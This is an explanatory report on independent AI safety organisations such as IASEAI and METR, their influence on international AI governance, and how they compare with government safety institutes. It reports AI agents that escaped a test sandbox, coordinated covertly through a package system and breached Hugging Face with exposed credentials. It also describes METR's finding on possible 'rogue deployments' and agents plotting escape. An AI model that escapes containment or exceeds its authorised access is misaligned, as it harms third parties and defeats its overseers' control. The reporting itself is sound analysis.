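# Independent AI safety and ethics organisations in international cooperation on AI risk

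## Who is trying to coordinate on AI risk, and what counts as influence?

Independent AI safety and ethics organisations are non-governmental non-profits that study the risks of artificial intelligence, test AI systems, or press governments and companies to make those systems safer. They include scholarly associations, think tanks, campaign groups and organisations that host talks. Many want governments to act together on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. None of these organisations can sign a treaty or pass a law, so they can affect either only by influencing those who can, and that influence is hard to see and easily exaggerated.

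### Why AI risk crosses borders

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models and datasets. The agents were run by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, which had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and put them in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the breach, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. The agents turned an internal package management system into a message board and used it to coordinate without human direction. After reaching the internet, they found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's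 infrastructure. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained full administrative control of at least one production node and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. OpenAI's agents had been trying to meet the test's goal, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. A later Reuters story, CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), reported that researchers who reviewed the activity found the agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May.

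Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, but the agents' route did not depend on that. Exposed credentials and software flaws work the same way from any country, and a victim in Singapore would have waited just as long for a warning. Analysts responding to the breach also used foreign technology, switching to a Chinese model because of the guardrails on commercial ones, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, told Reuters that technology available well outside the frontier laboratories already made such breaches possible. If he is right, a government that supervised every laboratory on its own territory would still leave its companies exposed to agents from elsewhere. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, drew a similar conclusion and called for mandatory independent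 testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation.

Before there was an incident to illustrate the general argument, a group of scientists meeting in Venice in 2024 asked governments to recognise AI safety as "a global public good", according to the statement reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In economics, a public good benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing to it. Each country therefore has some reason to leave the work to others, which is why the scientists wanted global governance rather than just separate national efforts.

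### Five types of organisation

Membership associations try to speak collectively for individuals and affiliated organisations. The one mentioned most often in this report is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit incorporated in November 2024. Its affiliate CDAC Network says it hopes to be a global civil-society voice on the subject.

Research institutes, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, write analysis for people who make or influence policy. Researchers from these two institutes worked together on *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a practical guide for anyone organising international meetings about AI safety. They drew on comparable past events, the literature about unofficial diplomacy and their own experience.

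Technical evaluators measure what models can do and how well their developers control them. METR, an American non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, gives the main finding, that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. METR had published this finding before the Hugging Face breach became public.

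Convenors bring together people who would otherwise not talk. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva mediation body founded in 1999, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the meetings.

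Advocacy and rights groups campaign for particular government decisions. Human Rights Watch has sought a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, campaigns for limits on advanced AI and also funds other organisations.

These types of organisation overlap, most visibly in their funding. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), records a recommended $1.95 million in general support, so an advocacy group is helping to fund a membership association. Independence is also a matter of degree. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models. Its donors include Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. CISS takes research commissions from Chinese ministries,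 including the foreign ministry, according to its *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告*, the Chinese account of the same dialogues. Such ties probably help an organisation reach officials, but they also give it something to lose by criticising those officials.

### "Safety" work and "ethics" work

People in the field often sort organisations by concern as well as by activity. "Safety" work usually means severe harms from very capable systems, such as loss of human control or help with building weapons. "Ethics" work deals more with what AI is already doing to people at work, in public services or in politics. METR's mission statement is about avoiding catastrophic mistakes, while the *SAIGE Council* at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2016, lists environmental sustainability, democracy and labour as topics.

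Safety work and ethics work rest on different evidence. A safety evaluator often has to use test results to argue that an event is possible before it has happened, whereas a labour organisation or digital rights group can usually point to somebody who has already lost a job or a benefit. The two also ask governments for different things. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) calls for countries of the Global South to form shared positions on public procurement, labour protections, local-language AI and dependence on foreign infrastructure. An agreement to limit the most dangerous frontier models might not address any of these issues.

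Still, the two camps' practical demands overlap considerably. Both want AI systems to be open to outside inspection and companies to disclose what goes wrong, and either could have signed Casar's list. Some organisations deliberately span both camps. Helen McElhinney, CDAC Network's executive director, sits on IASEAI's Council and chairs its working group on transparency and the "right to know".

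### Where governments meet

Governments discuss AI risk with one another in four main settings:

- the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023;
- United Nations bodies, including the General Assembly and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons;
- the institute network, which government AI safety institutes formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have since renamed;
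- bilateral talks, such as those between the United States and China.

Commitments made in these settings may be binding or voluntary. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and a state that breaks it violates international law, even if nobody can force it to comply. Summit declarations and company safety pledges are normally voluntary, so a signatory that drops one may damage its reputation but breaks no law. This is partly why voluntary commitments are quicker to agree on.

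States decide who else takes part. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that they typically involve non-state actors in consultations but keep control of final decisions and their implementation. In a model by Tallberg and colleagues (2018), NGOs gain access to international organisations by supplying information that policymakers need but cannot produce efficiently themselves. By that reasoning, an evaluator with first-hand knowledge of unreleased models has a good deal to offer in return for access.

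Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between officials, Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, and Track 2 involves only private experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses the last two terms for meetings that include people other than serving officials. Neither carries official weight, as the United States Institute of Peace explains, but both let participants say things that their governments cannot or will not say, and both can keep a channel open when officials have stopped speaking. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that in May 2024 American and Chinese envoys held their first official talks on AI in Geneva (Track 1), while experts from the two countries, many with close government ties, met in Thailand (Track 2). A series of meetings can also change track. The Chinese account of the China–Europe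 meetings suggests inviting officials as observers in future, which would move them towards Track 1.5.

### Five levels of influence

Organisations that lobby governments like to report on their activity, such as meetings held, statements signed and officials briefed. Studies of NGOs have often confused such activity with its effects, as Andresen and Gulbrandsen complain in their work on environmental groups and climate policy. Five levels help to distinguish the two.

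1. Attention: people with power start to treat the issue as a real one. For close to a decade almost nobody beyond a few small NGOs took up the call to ban "killer robots", and that changed only when Human Rights Watch published a report on the subject, according to World Politics Review.
2. Access: the organisation gets to speak to those who decide. NGOs have had places at the Internet Governance Forum and at ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names. Commercial and government interests largely dominated the discussions anyway, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes.
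3. Wording: the organisation's ideas or phrases turn up in an official text. Before the UN's Rio+20 summit on sustainable development in 2012, a small Canadian group, We Canada, submitted three policy requests, and loose versions of two of them appeared in the first negotiating draft.
4. Commitment: somebody promises to act. METR prototyped a scheme under which developers would strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities rose, and says that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea.
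5. Behaviour: somebody acts differently. Four companies opened their most capable internal models to METR for the Frontier Risk Report, which they would hardly have done if no such evaluator had existed.

Access differs from the other levels because it only gives an organisation the chance to influence someone. The examples for the two highest levels come from companies, which can change their practices far more easily than a group of rival states can. Even companies may promise much more than they do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced stricter network restrictions and more isolated testing environments. This announcement is a commitment, and only an examination of later tests could establish whether OpenAI's behaviour changed.

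### Why presence and timing prove little

The most useful tools for judging such claims come from the study of environmental treaties. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) proposed that NGOs have influence when they intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. In a 2008 version they added that the behaviour must differ "from what would have occurred otherwise". Under this definition, an organisation does not have influence if it asks for something governments were already going to do.

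Klohn's (2012) thesis on the preparations for Rio+20, *NGO Influence at UN Negotiations*, explains how to apply the framework. The researcher gathers evidence of what the NGOs did, including how they communicated with negotiators, what access they had and what leverage they brought. The researcher also gathers evidence of what happened in the talks, such as whether the final agreement contains text the NGOs drafted or whether a key state changed its position. To connect the two, the researcher uses process tracing to reconstruct the chain of events from the NGO's message to the negotiator's action, and counterfactual analysis to consider how the talks would have gone without the NGO. The framework also requires several kinds of source, because NGOs tend to overstate their part and officials to understate it.

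Betsill and Corell apply these methods to five indicators. Three concern the negotiation process (how people understand the issue, what gets onto the agenda and what positions key actors take), and two concern the agreement's procedures and substance. *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011) explains the scoring. Influence is low if the NGOs tried but succeeded on none of the indicators, medium if they shaped part of the process, and high if they shaped the process and a researcher can also link their participation to the outcome. The scale does not cover what parties do after they sign the agreement, which is the level called behaviour above.

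Rietig tested the framework on the 2009 climate talks, which show that high attendance does not guarantee influence. More than 30,000 people came to the Copenhagen conference that December, about 20,000 of them from civil society. Heads of state discarded the text their negotiators had prepared, and a small group of countries drafted a replacement, which the conference merely acknowledged.

Some outsiders did influence that year's negotiations, but Rietig, who interviewed 21 government representatives and sat in on 84 meetings, found that attending was not enough. Academics had most effect when they reached a government before it had fixed its national position. Reputation and initiative also helped, as did personal contacts who could get them into a delegation or show them the negotiating text. Betsill had observed that influence does not necessarily fall when organisers restrict access,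 but Rietig accepts this only for people who already know the delegates and can get round the restriction. If AI diplomacy works similarly, attendance at a summit is a poor guide to influence, and the contacts that matter will have taken place months earlier and left little public record.

Matching words are also weak evidence of influence. Klohn worked with We Canada and had an interest in claiming the Rio+20 draft as a victory. But the organisers had received 493 other submissions from non-state groups and 100 from member states, and We Canada's wording did not survive. Klohn concedes that the ideas might have reached the draft anyway. Researchers call this over-determination. Several causes were each enough to produce the result, so researchers cannot tell from the result which one did. Casar's statement raises the same difficulty. A campaigner who had spent years asking for independent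 testing could take credit for it, but a breach of that kind might well have led a congressman who had never met a campaigner to make the same demand.

Governments have trouble measuring their own diplomacy for much the same reasons. K4D's *Defining and Measuring Diplomatic Influence* (2021), a literature review, found no straightforward indicators. The evaluations it examined used intermediate goals as proxies for long-term influence and assessed whether an activity had contributed to a result rather than caused it.

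Timing alone is not enough to show even that an organisation contributed to an outcome. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) recounts that IASEAI closed its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, with a ten-point call to action just before the AI Action Summit in the same city. Even if the summit's declaration had echoed one of the ten points, the order of events would have been weak evidence of influence, because governments usually negotiate such texts well in advance. Rietig's finding on timing suggests that a call published so late reaches delegations whose positions are already fixed. An earlier draft of the declaration without the echoed phrase, and an official who remembered where the phrase came from, would be much better evidence.

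## What is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI?

IASEAI, which issued the call to action in Paris, is a young membership association led by Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, he described it as a "global, democratic, scientific and professional society", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Russell said the association has to work out how to build safe systems and make sure that nobody builds unsafe ones. He considers international coordination essential to the second task because harms such as psychological damage to young people or loss of human control cross borders.

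### Origins and structure

Russell began chairing a steering committee in May 2024, six months after the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, and IASEAI incorporated that November. CDAC Network, which works on humanitarian response, says the reason was stalled momentum towards cooperative AI governance. Governments were still cooperating in 2024, when their AI safety institutes formed a network. But only state bodies belong to it, so it did not provide the civil-society voice that the committee wanted. The complaint about momentum fits 2025 better. Safety campaigners at that year's Paris summit lamented that possible economic benefits had displaced their concerns, according to *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

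IASEAI has a board and a Council. The Council develops the association's policies and gives strategic guidance on its work in community, research, policy and education. Its Community Committee includes Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance. Company employees therefore help guide an association that wants enforceable rules instead of industry self-regulation. Working groups cover particular subjects. Helen McElhinney's group on the "right to know" deals with whether people can find out when an AI system is shaping decisions about them, a question that applies to ordinary software as well as frontier models.

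IASEAI's policy work consists mostly of position papers on standards, regulation, international cooperation and research funding. The association also gives research awards, holds webinars for members and runs an annual conference, which is by far its most visible activity.

Russell's word "democratic" may describe an intention more than the current situation. In January 2026, over a year after incorporation, his title was still president pro tempore, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial summary of the first members' question-and-answer webinar. Mark Nitzberg was interim executive director, and CDAC says McElhinney was "appointed" to the Council. Provisional leadership is normal in a new organisation, but it matters more in one that hopes to speak for its members, because officials may reasonably ask who chose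 its leaders.

The size of the membership is known only roughly. On 20 February 2026, Russell spoke of several thousand members and nearly 200 affiliated organisations. An undated CDAC page gives a figure of more than 2,000 members. Stellar Moments reported 136 affiliates three weeks before Russell's speech, so either dozens of organisations joined in between or the later figure was rounded up.

The affiliates are a mixed group that includes the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford and Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank that announced in November 2025 that it had joined (Renaissance Numérique, 2025). These two and CDAC explain their affiliation in terms of shared aims, research and dialogue, and none mentions a duty to support IASEAI's positions. Governments should therefore probably not treat a proposal from IASEAI as coming from 200 organisations.

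### Who pays for it

The Future of Life Institute has recommended two grants to IASEAI, totalling $3.8 million. It recommended $1.85 million in a notice dated 1 February 2025, five days before IASEAI's first conference, and $1.95 million in a notice dated 17 July 2026. Both grants are for general support, so IASEAI can spend them on salaries and running costs rather than on a project the donor chooses. The notices do not include IASEAI's total income, so the grants' share of it is unclear. However, IASEAI probably relies heavily on donors, since its first conference was free to attend and brought in no ticket sales.

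The Future of Life Institute has other links to IASEAI. Its president, Max Tegmark, gave a keynote at the first IASEAI conference. The institute also sponsored AI Safety Connect, which organised the New Delhi event with IASEAI as a co-host. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, sat on the panel there. When IASEAI and the institute ask a government for the same thing, the government has some reason not to treat them as two fully independent voices, even if the institute, as a donor, never tells IASEAI what to say.

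### The 2025 conference

IASEAI held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Participation was by invitation, and applicants had to send a statement of interest or propose a talk or poster, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. CDAC says the event drew "thousands of participants". That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 1,300 registrations Russell reported for the following year's conference, unless CDAC counted livestream viewers.

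ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, lists three Nobel laureates among the speakers: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa. Anca Dragan, who led AI safety at Google DeepMind, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, also gave keynotes. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) and Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* both report that national governments took part, but neither names a country.

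Russell opened by comparing humanity to passengers about to board an aeroplane that would have to stay in the air forever, and for which nobody had set any safety standards. Forrester, a business research firm, found an overwhelming consensus among the leading speakers that nobody should pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can) without knowing how to control it. Dragan argued that there was a clear technical path to misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

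Speakers differed more over what governments should do about it. Tegmark wanted them to prevent AGI, and said society could get useful applications, such as better healthcare, from what he called "tool AI". Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* reports that Tegmark cited drug regulation in the United States as proof that such control is possible, since pharmaceutical companies do not tell the regulator that next year's release is inevitable. The analogy works best inside one country. A drug company needs approval to sell its product to the public, whereas a laboratory can build a dangerous AI system and run it internally without selling it. A foreign laboratory could do so beyond the regulator's reach.

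Gillian Hadfield, a professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins University, made a less drastic proposal, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. She said nobody yet knows what limits and standards to set, so governments should first build the legal and regulatory capacity to respond once those are known. Her proposal has the advantage that a government can start alone, whereas Tegmark's needs nearly all the governments that host capable laboratories to act together.

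In his keynote, Hinton argued that AI systems understand what they process in much the way people do. He said they have one great advantage over people, which is that they can synchronise trillions of bits at once, while people pass on knowledge in small pieces. He compared the dispute about machine understanding to the arguments over climate change before scientists reached a consensus, and warned that without agreement people will misjudge what AI can do.

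Some technical work also addressed how to represent human values. AI developers commonly ask people to choose between pairs of answers, use those choices to fit a statistical model that scores answers, and train the AI to produce answers that score well. Evi Micha examined this method using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. She showed that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a common way to calculate the scores, violates some basic principles for combining preferences, and she proposed other rules. Such results complicate any international agreement that AI should follow "human values", since the signatories would still have to decide how to combine the values of people who disagree.

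### The ten-point call to action

IASEAI based its closing call on the research and discussions at the conference and addressed it to lawmakers, academics and the public. It asked them to recognise the significance of new developments in AI, prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increase publicly funded research. It also recommended binding safety standards and global cooperation.

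These demands depend on other countries to very different degrees:

- Recognising the significance of AI and paying for more research require no foreign partner, although countries that share research costs would get more for their money.
- Preventing disruption is partly domestic. A legislature can regulate how its own courts, schools and employers use AI, but it has less control over what people abroad do with AI to its voters.
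- Binding safety standards can begin in one large market, where foreign companies will accept them in order to sell. They need international agreement if they are to cover systems that a company abroad builds and uses only internally.
- Global cooperation cannot be done alone by definition, and it is also the vaguest of these requests, because a government could satisfy it by attending a meeting.

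The governments meeting a few days later started with different concerns. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the summit's official statement, which opens with the public interest, the digital divide between countries and faster progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It names science as one of its three main principles, along with open AI models and policy standards. The word "science" is far too common to be evidence that IASEAI's request for research funding influenced the statement.

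The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's pledges, as the Center for AI Policy noted. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said that overregulation could "strangle" AI development. So even if the Paris text had included IASEAI's ten points word for word, they would not have had the support of the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

### The 2026 conference

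UNESCO co-hosted the second conference, which ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House, also in Paris. A Forbes article excerpted in Fathom's *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. This is compatible with Russell's figure of 1,300, which is the number of registrations and presumably includes people who were not researchers or did not attend.

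The United States sent no meaningful delegation, according to a second-hand account on The Gentle Light, a website that summarised an article about the event. The US government had announced in July 2025 that it was leaving UNESCO, so its officials may have stayed away from UNESCO's building regardless of their views on AI safety.

Russell spent part of his speech listing warning signs. He asked the audience to imagine that the world had set safety tests for AGI and that systems had started to fail them all, and said, with some irony, that people would surely respond. His examples included agents that escaped human control or plotted to do so, and chatbots that encouraged people to harm themselves. Some AI systems had emailed him, unprompted, to say that they were sentient or deserved rights.

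He was more hopeful about politics than a year earlier. After the summit in India the week before, he sensed that "the pendulum is swinging back" towards taking safety seriously. He thought that middle powers, influential countries other than the United States and China, were open to stricter regulation, citing the European Union's rules. Company leaders had also suggested a pause if their competitors could be persuaded to join. Each of these hopes depends on others acting. A middle power can regulate its own market but not an American or Chinese laboratory, and a company that will pause only if its competitors do may never have to pause.

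Other sessions dealt with how to check on AI systems and the people in charge of them. Participants proposed independent oversight and verification. *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26* (Werner, 2026) announced a full-day workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?". On another panel, described in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, April Yoder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy presented its index of AI and democratic values, and Nathan Walker presented one on AI and human rights. IASEAI's programme combines safety and ethics, which few organisations in the field attempt on this scale.

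### Influence so far

IASEAI has been most successful at gaining access to international institutions and senior officials. Within two years of incorporating, it had held conferences on the premises of two intergovernmental organisations and attracted a senior UN official as a speaker. In New Delhi it co-hosted a panel with the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, a vice-president of the World Bank and the digital ministers of Singapore and Malaysia.

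Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, used an example from aviation to explain what a small state wants from scientists. When Singapore's airport began to handle very large jets, officials needed research, tests and simulations to decide how long the next aircraft should wait before taking off behind one. Airlines would struggle if every country set a different wait. Teo thought AI standards would need the same kind of work. She named IASEAI, AI Safety Connect and an OECD partnership among the international efforts that governments cannot do without.

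Teo's remark was a public endorsement by a serving minister, which many NGOs never get. But it was also a courtesy to a co-host who was in the room, and she did not mention anything Singapore had done because of IASEAI.

Russell's own reputation and contacts also make it hard to judge how much credit IASEAI deserves. He was dealing with governments and their advisers well before IASEAI could have arranged it. He belongs to an OECD expert group on the future of AI, and the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series whose Venice meeting called AI safety a global public good, lists him as a participant. The Singapore Conference on AI's profile, *Stuart RUSSELL*, records that he also took part in Singapore's own 2025 gathering of AI researchers. Teo's government could therefore have learned his views without IASEAI, and he might well have been on that stage in New Delhi as a Berkeley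 professor. Press attention is similarly hard to credit to IASEAI, since AFP's report of the 2026 conference is almost entirely about what Russell said.

The association can more plausibly claim credit for what one professor could not have done alone. It gave less famous researchers a place to present work to officials, brought a humanitarian network and a children's safety group into the same body as AI scientists, and built a membership that could outlast its president. These could help it gain influence later, but under Betsill and Corell's definition they do not count as influence until they change what a negotiator does.

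There is almost no record of IASEAI influencing official wording, commitments or behaviour. Cormann told the New Delhi audience that "occasionally we should slow down", and even pause, to test and audit AI systems. IASEAI's members would mostly agree, but Cormann did not credit the association with the idea, and the OECD was working on AI principles long before IASEAI existed. In September 2026 IASEAI signed a joint statement on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, but its signature does not commit any government to anything.

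Two years is a short time to judge an organisation of this kind, given that the campaign against autonomous weapons had little influence for most of a decade. Still, the timing of IASEAI's conferences has not helped it influence the AI summits. Its first conference probably came too late to shape the Paris summit, and its second took place the week after the Indian one. The next summit is due in Switzerland in 2027, and AI Safety Connect plans to convene there. Rietig's findings suggest that IASEAI would be more likely to get a phrase into that summit's declaration by working with national delegations in the months beforehand.

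### Does it mainly convene people who already agree?

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that sent a representative to the 2025 conference, wrote that the event "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". This criticism is harder to dismiss because the group shares IASEAI's concerns. It argued that the debate has to include people who doubt the case for regulation because of economic competition, national security or a general dislike of government oversight. The admission rules asked for a statement of interest, which must have made the problem worse because few sceptics would write one.

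Forrester noted that governments and AI vendors attended, but the businesses that buy AI were "conspicuously absent". It thinks these customers have the most leverage to demand safer products.

Dragan worked for one of the companies that the other speakers wanted to restrain. Participants also disagreed about bias. Some said that nobody can remove it, while others proposed ways to reduce it, including a scheme by the philosopher Derek Leben that combines several measures of fairness and ranks them by priority. But people who disagree about measures of fairness can still agree that governments should regulate AI, which is the question that divides the governments.

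IASEAI's own speakers have made arguments that could be used to defend it. Hinton's comparison with climate science implies that experts have to settle some questions among themselves before governments will listen, and a meeting of broadly like-minded people is a sensible place to do that. Russell's 2026 speech suggests that sceptics need not attend. He told his audience that their job was to "inform and mobilise" public opinion so that political representatives would act. That strategy might work on elected governments, but it offers no obvious way to influence the Chinese government, and a society of a few thousand members, many of them academics, seems ill-suited to mass persuasion.

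Four days earlier in New Delhi, Teo had described to Russell a difficulty with his hope for the middle powers. She said that the technology Singaporeans rely on comes from elsewhere, and that countries like hers "don't always get to set the rules".

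## How do these bodies differ from government AI safety institutes?

Singapore's AI Safety Institute gives it one way to check the foreign technology that Teo worried about. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University became the institute in May 2024, with about S$10 million a year. Around ten governments now have such a body to test advanced AI models and advise ministers about them. The tests resemble METR's, and often the same companies supply the models. But these institutes belong to the state, so ministers can rename them, move them between departments or tell them to stop publishing. The British and American governments between them did all three in 2025 and 2026.

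### The main institutes in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute is among the oldest government institutes and probably the strongest. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. By February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. Its testers have reportedly found several serious weaknesses in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. The institute also maintains Inspect, an open-source tool that companies, governments and academics can use to run standard safety tests. British governments have been reluctant to legislate on AI, so the institute can examine only what companies agree to show it.

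The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. It too relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have had theirs since Joe Biden's presidency, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

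CAISSI tests models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, work that would suit any evaluator. Some of its other duties would be unusual for a non-profit. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre examines "adversary" systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It also represents the United States abroad, where it is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The officials who meet other countries' testers therefore have instructions to resist some of the rules that testing might support.

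The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, both tests AI models and regulates their developers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and seek changes if a developer breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. These powers cover models on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only internally may not be covered.

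Most of the other government institutes are small. Japan's has about 23 people, and South Korea planned for at least 30. Canada has set aside C$50 million over five years, and Australia, which announced its institute in November 2025, has set aside A$29.9 million over four. Institutes this small would struggle to test every important model alone, which is one reason to share the work.

China's official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing research institutions rather than a single state laboratory. A separate body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), also works with foreign researchers.

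### Renaming and political control

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Observers concluded that it would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech.

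Its research has been broader than the new name implies. In December 2025 the institute reported that nearly 10% of British citizens used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week. Another of its studies found that further training for political persuasion made language models up to 51% more persuasive but less accurate. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's parent department and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute has continued testing through a change of name and a change of department in under three years.

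The American institute changed more. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. Its latest name follows a presidential order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Scientists already use that term for AI that surpasses people at every task, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), so foreign colleagues now have to remember that "SI" in an American document means ordinary AI models.

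The difference lies more in who controls staff and publications than in the name. In April 2026 the White House asked the new director of the US government's AI testing centre, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting, a request some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement stayed for a few months. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, also reports that the White House had made the centre take down its announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials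 to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

NIST has posted news of the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The centre is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft NIST guidance about measuring uplift, meaning how much AI improves someone's ability to carry out a task. Outsiders can still read about the centre's methods and at least one Chinese competitor, but they apparently no longer get its findings on American models.

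Critics of the centre's move towards the White House told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Not all of the industry has opposed testing. OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities in the same month that officials stopped its reports. The critics have the better case on publication, because the government has already used its control to withhold results, while the extra money is still only a possibility.

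American politics can also affect a foreign institute. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, the Trump administration had blocked American companies from giving models to the British institute, and lifted the block about a month after signing a safety accord with those companies in September 2026. During the block, the British testers' mandate, budget and signed agreements did not guarantee them early access to American models.

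### Institutes and independent organisations compared

| | Government institutes | Independent organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Ministers choose the priorities and can change them; the EU AI Office also enforces the AI Act | The organisation chooses its own, within what donors will pay for |
| Legal powers over companies | The EU AI Office can demand documents and impose fines; the British and American institutes rely on consent | None |
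| Access to unreleased models and secrets | Tests before release under voluntary agreements; CAISSI also coordinates with intelligence agencies | Ranges from none to METR's near-employee access at Anthropic |
| Funding | Public money: $10 million a year in the United States, about eight times as much in Britain | Donations and grants, some from governments; METR takes no money from AI companies |
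| Freedom to publish | Ministers or the White House can stop a report | Governments do not approve reports, but contracts with companies can restrict them |
| Accountability | To ministers and legislatures; Congress asked in August 2026 why CAISSI's reports had stopped | To boards, donors and readers, none of whom the public elects |
| Contact with rival states | Depends on foreign policy; the institute network has no Chinese member | Mostly free to meet anyone who will meet them |

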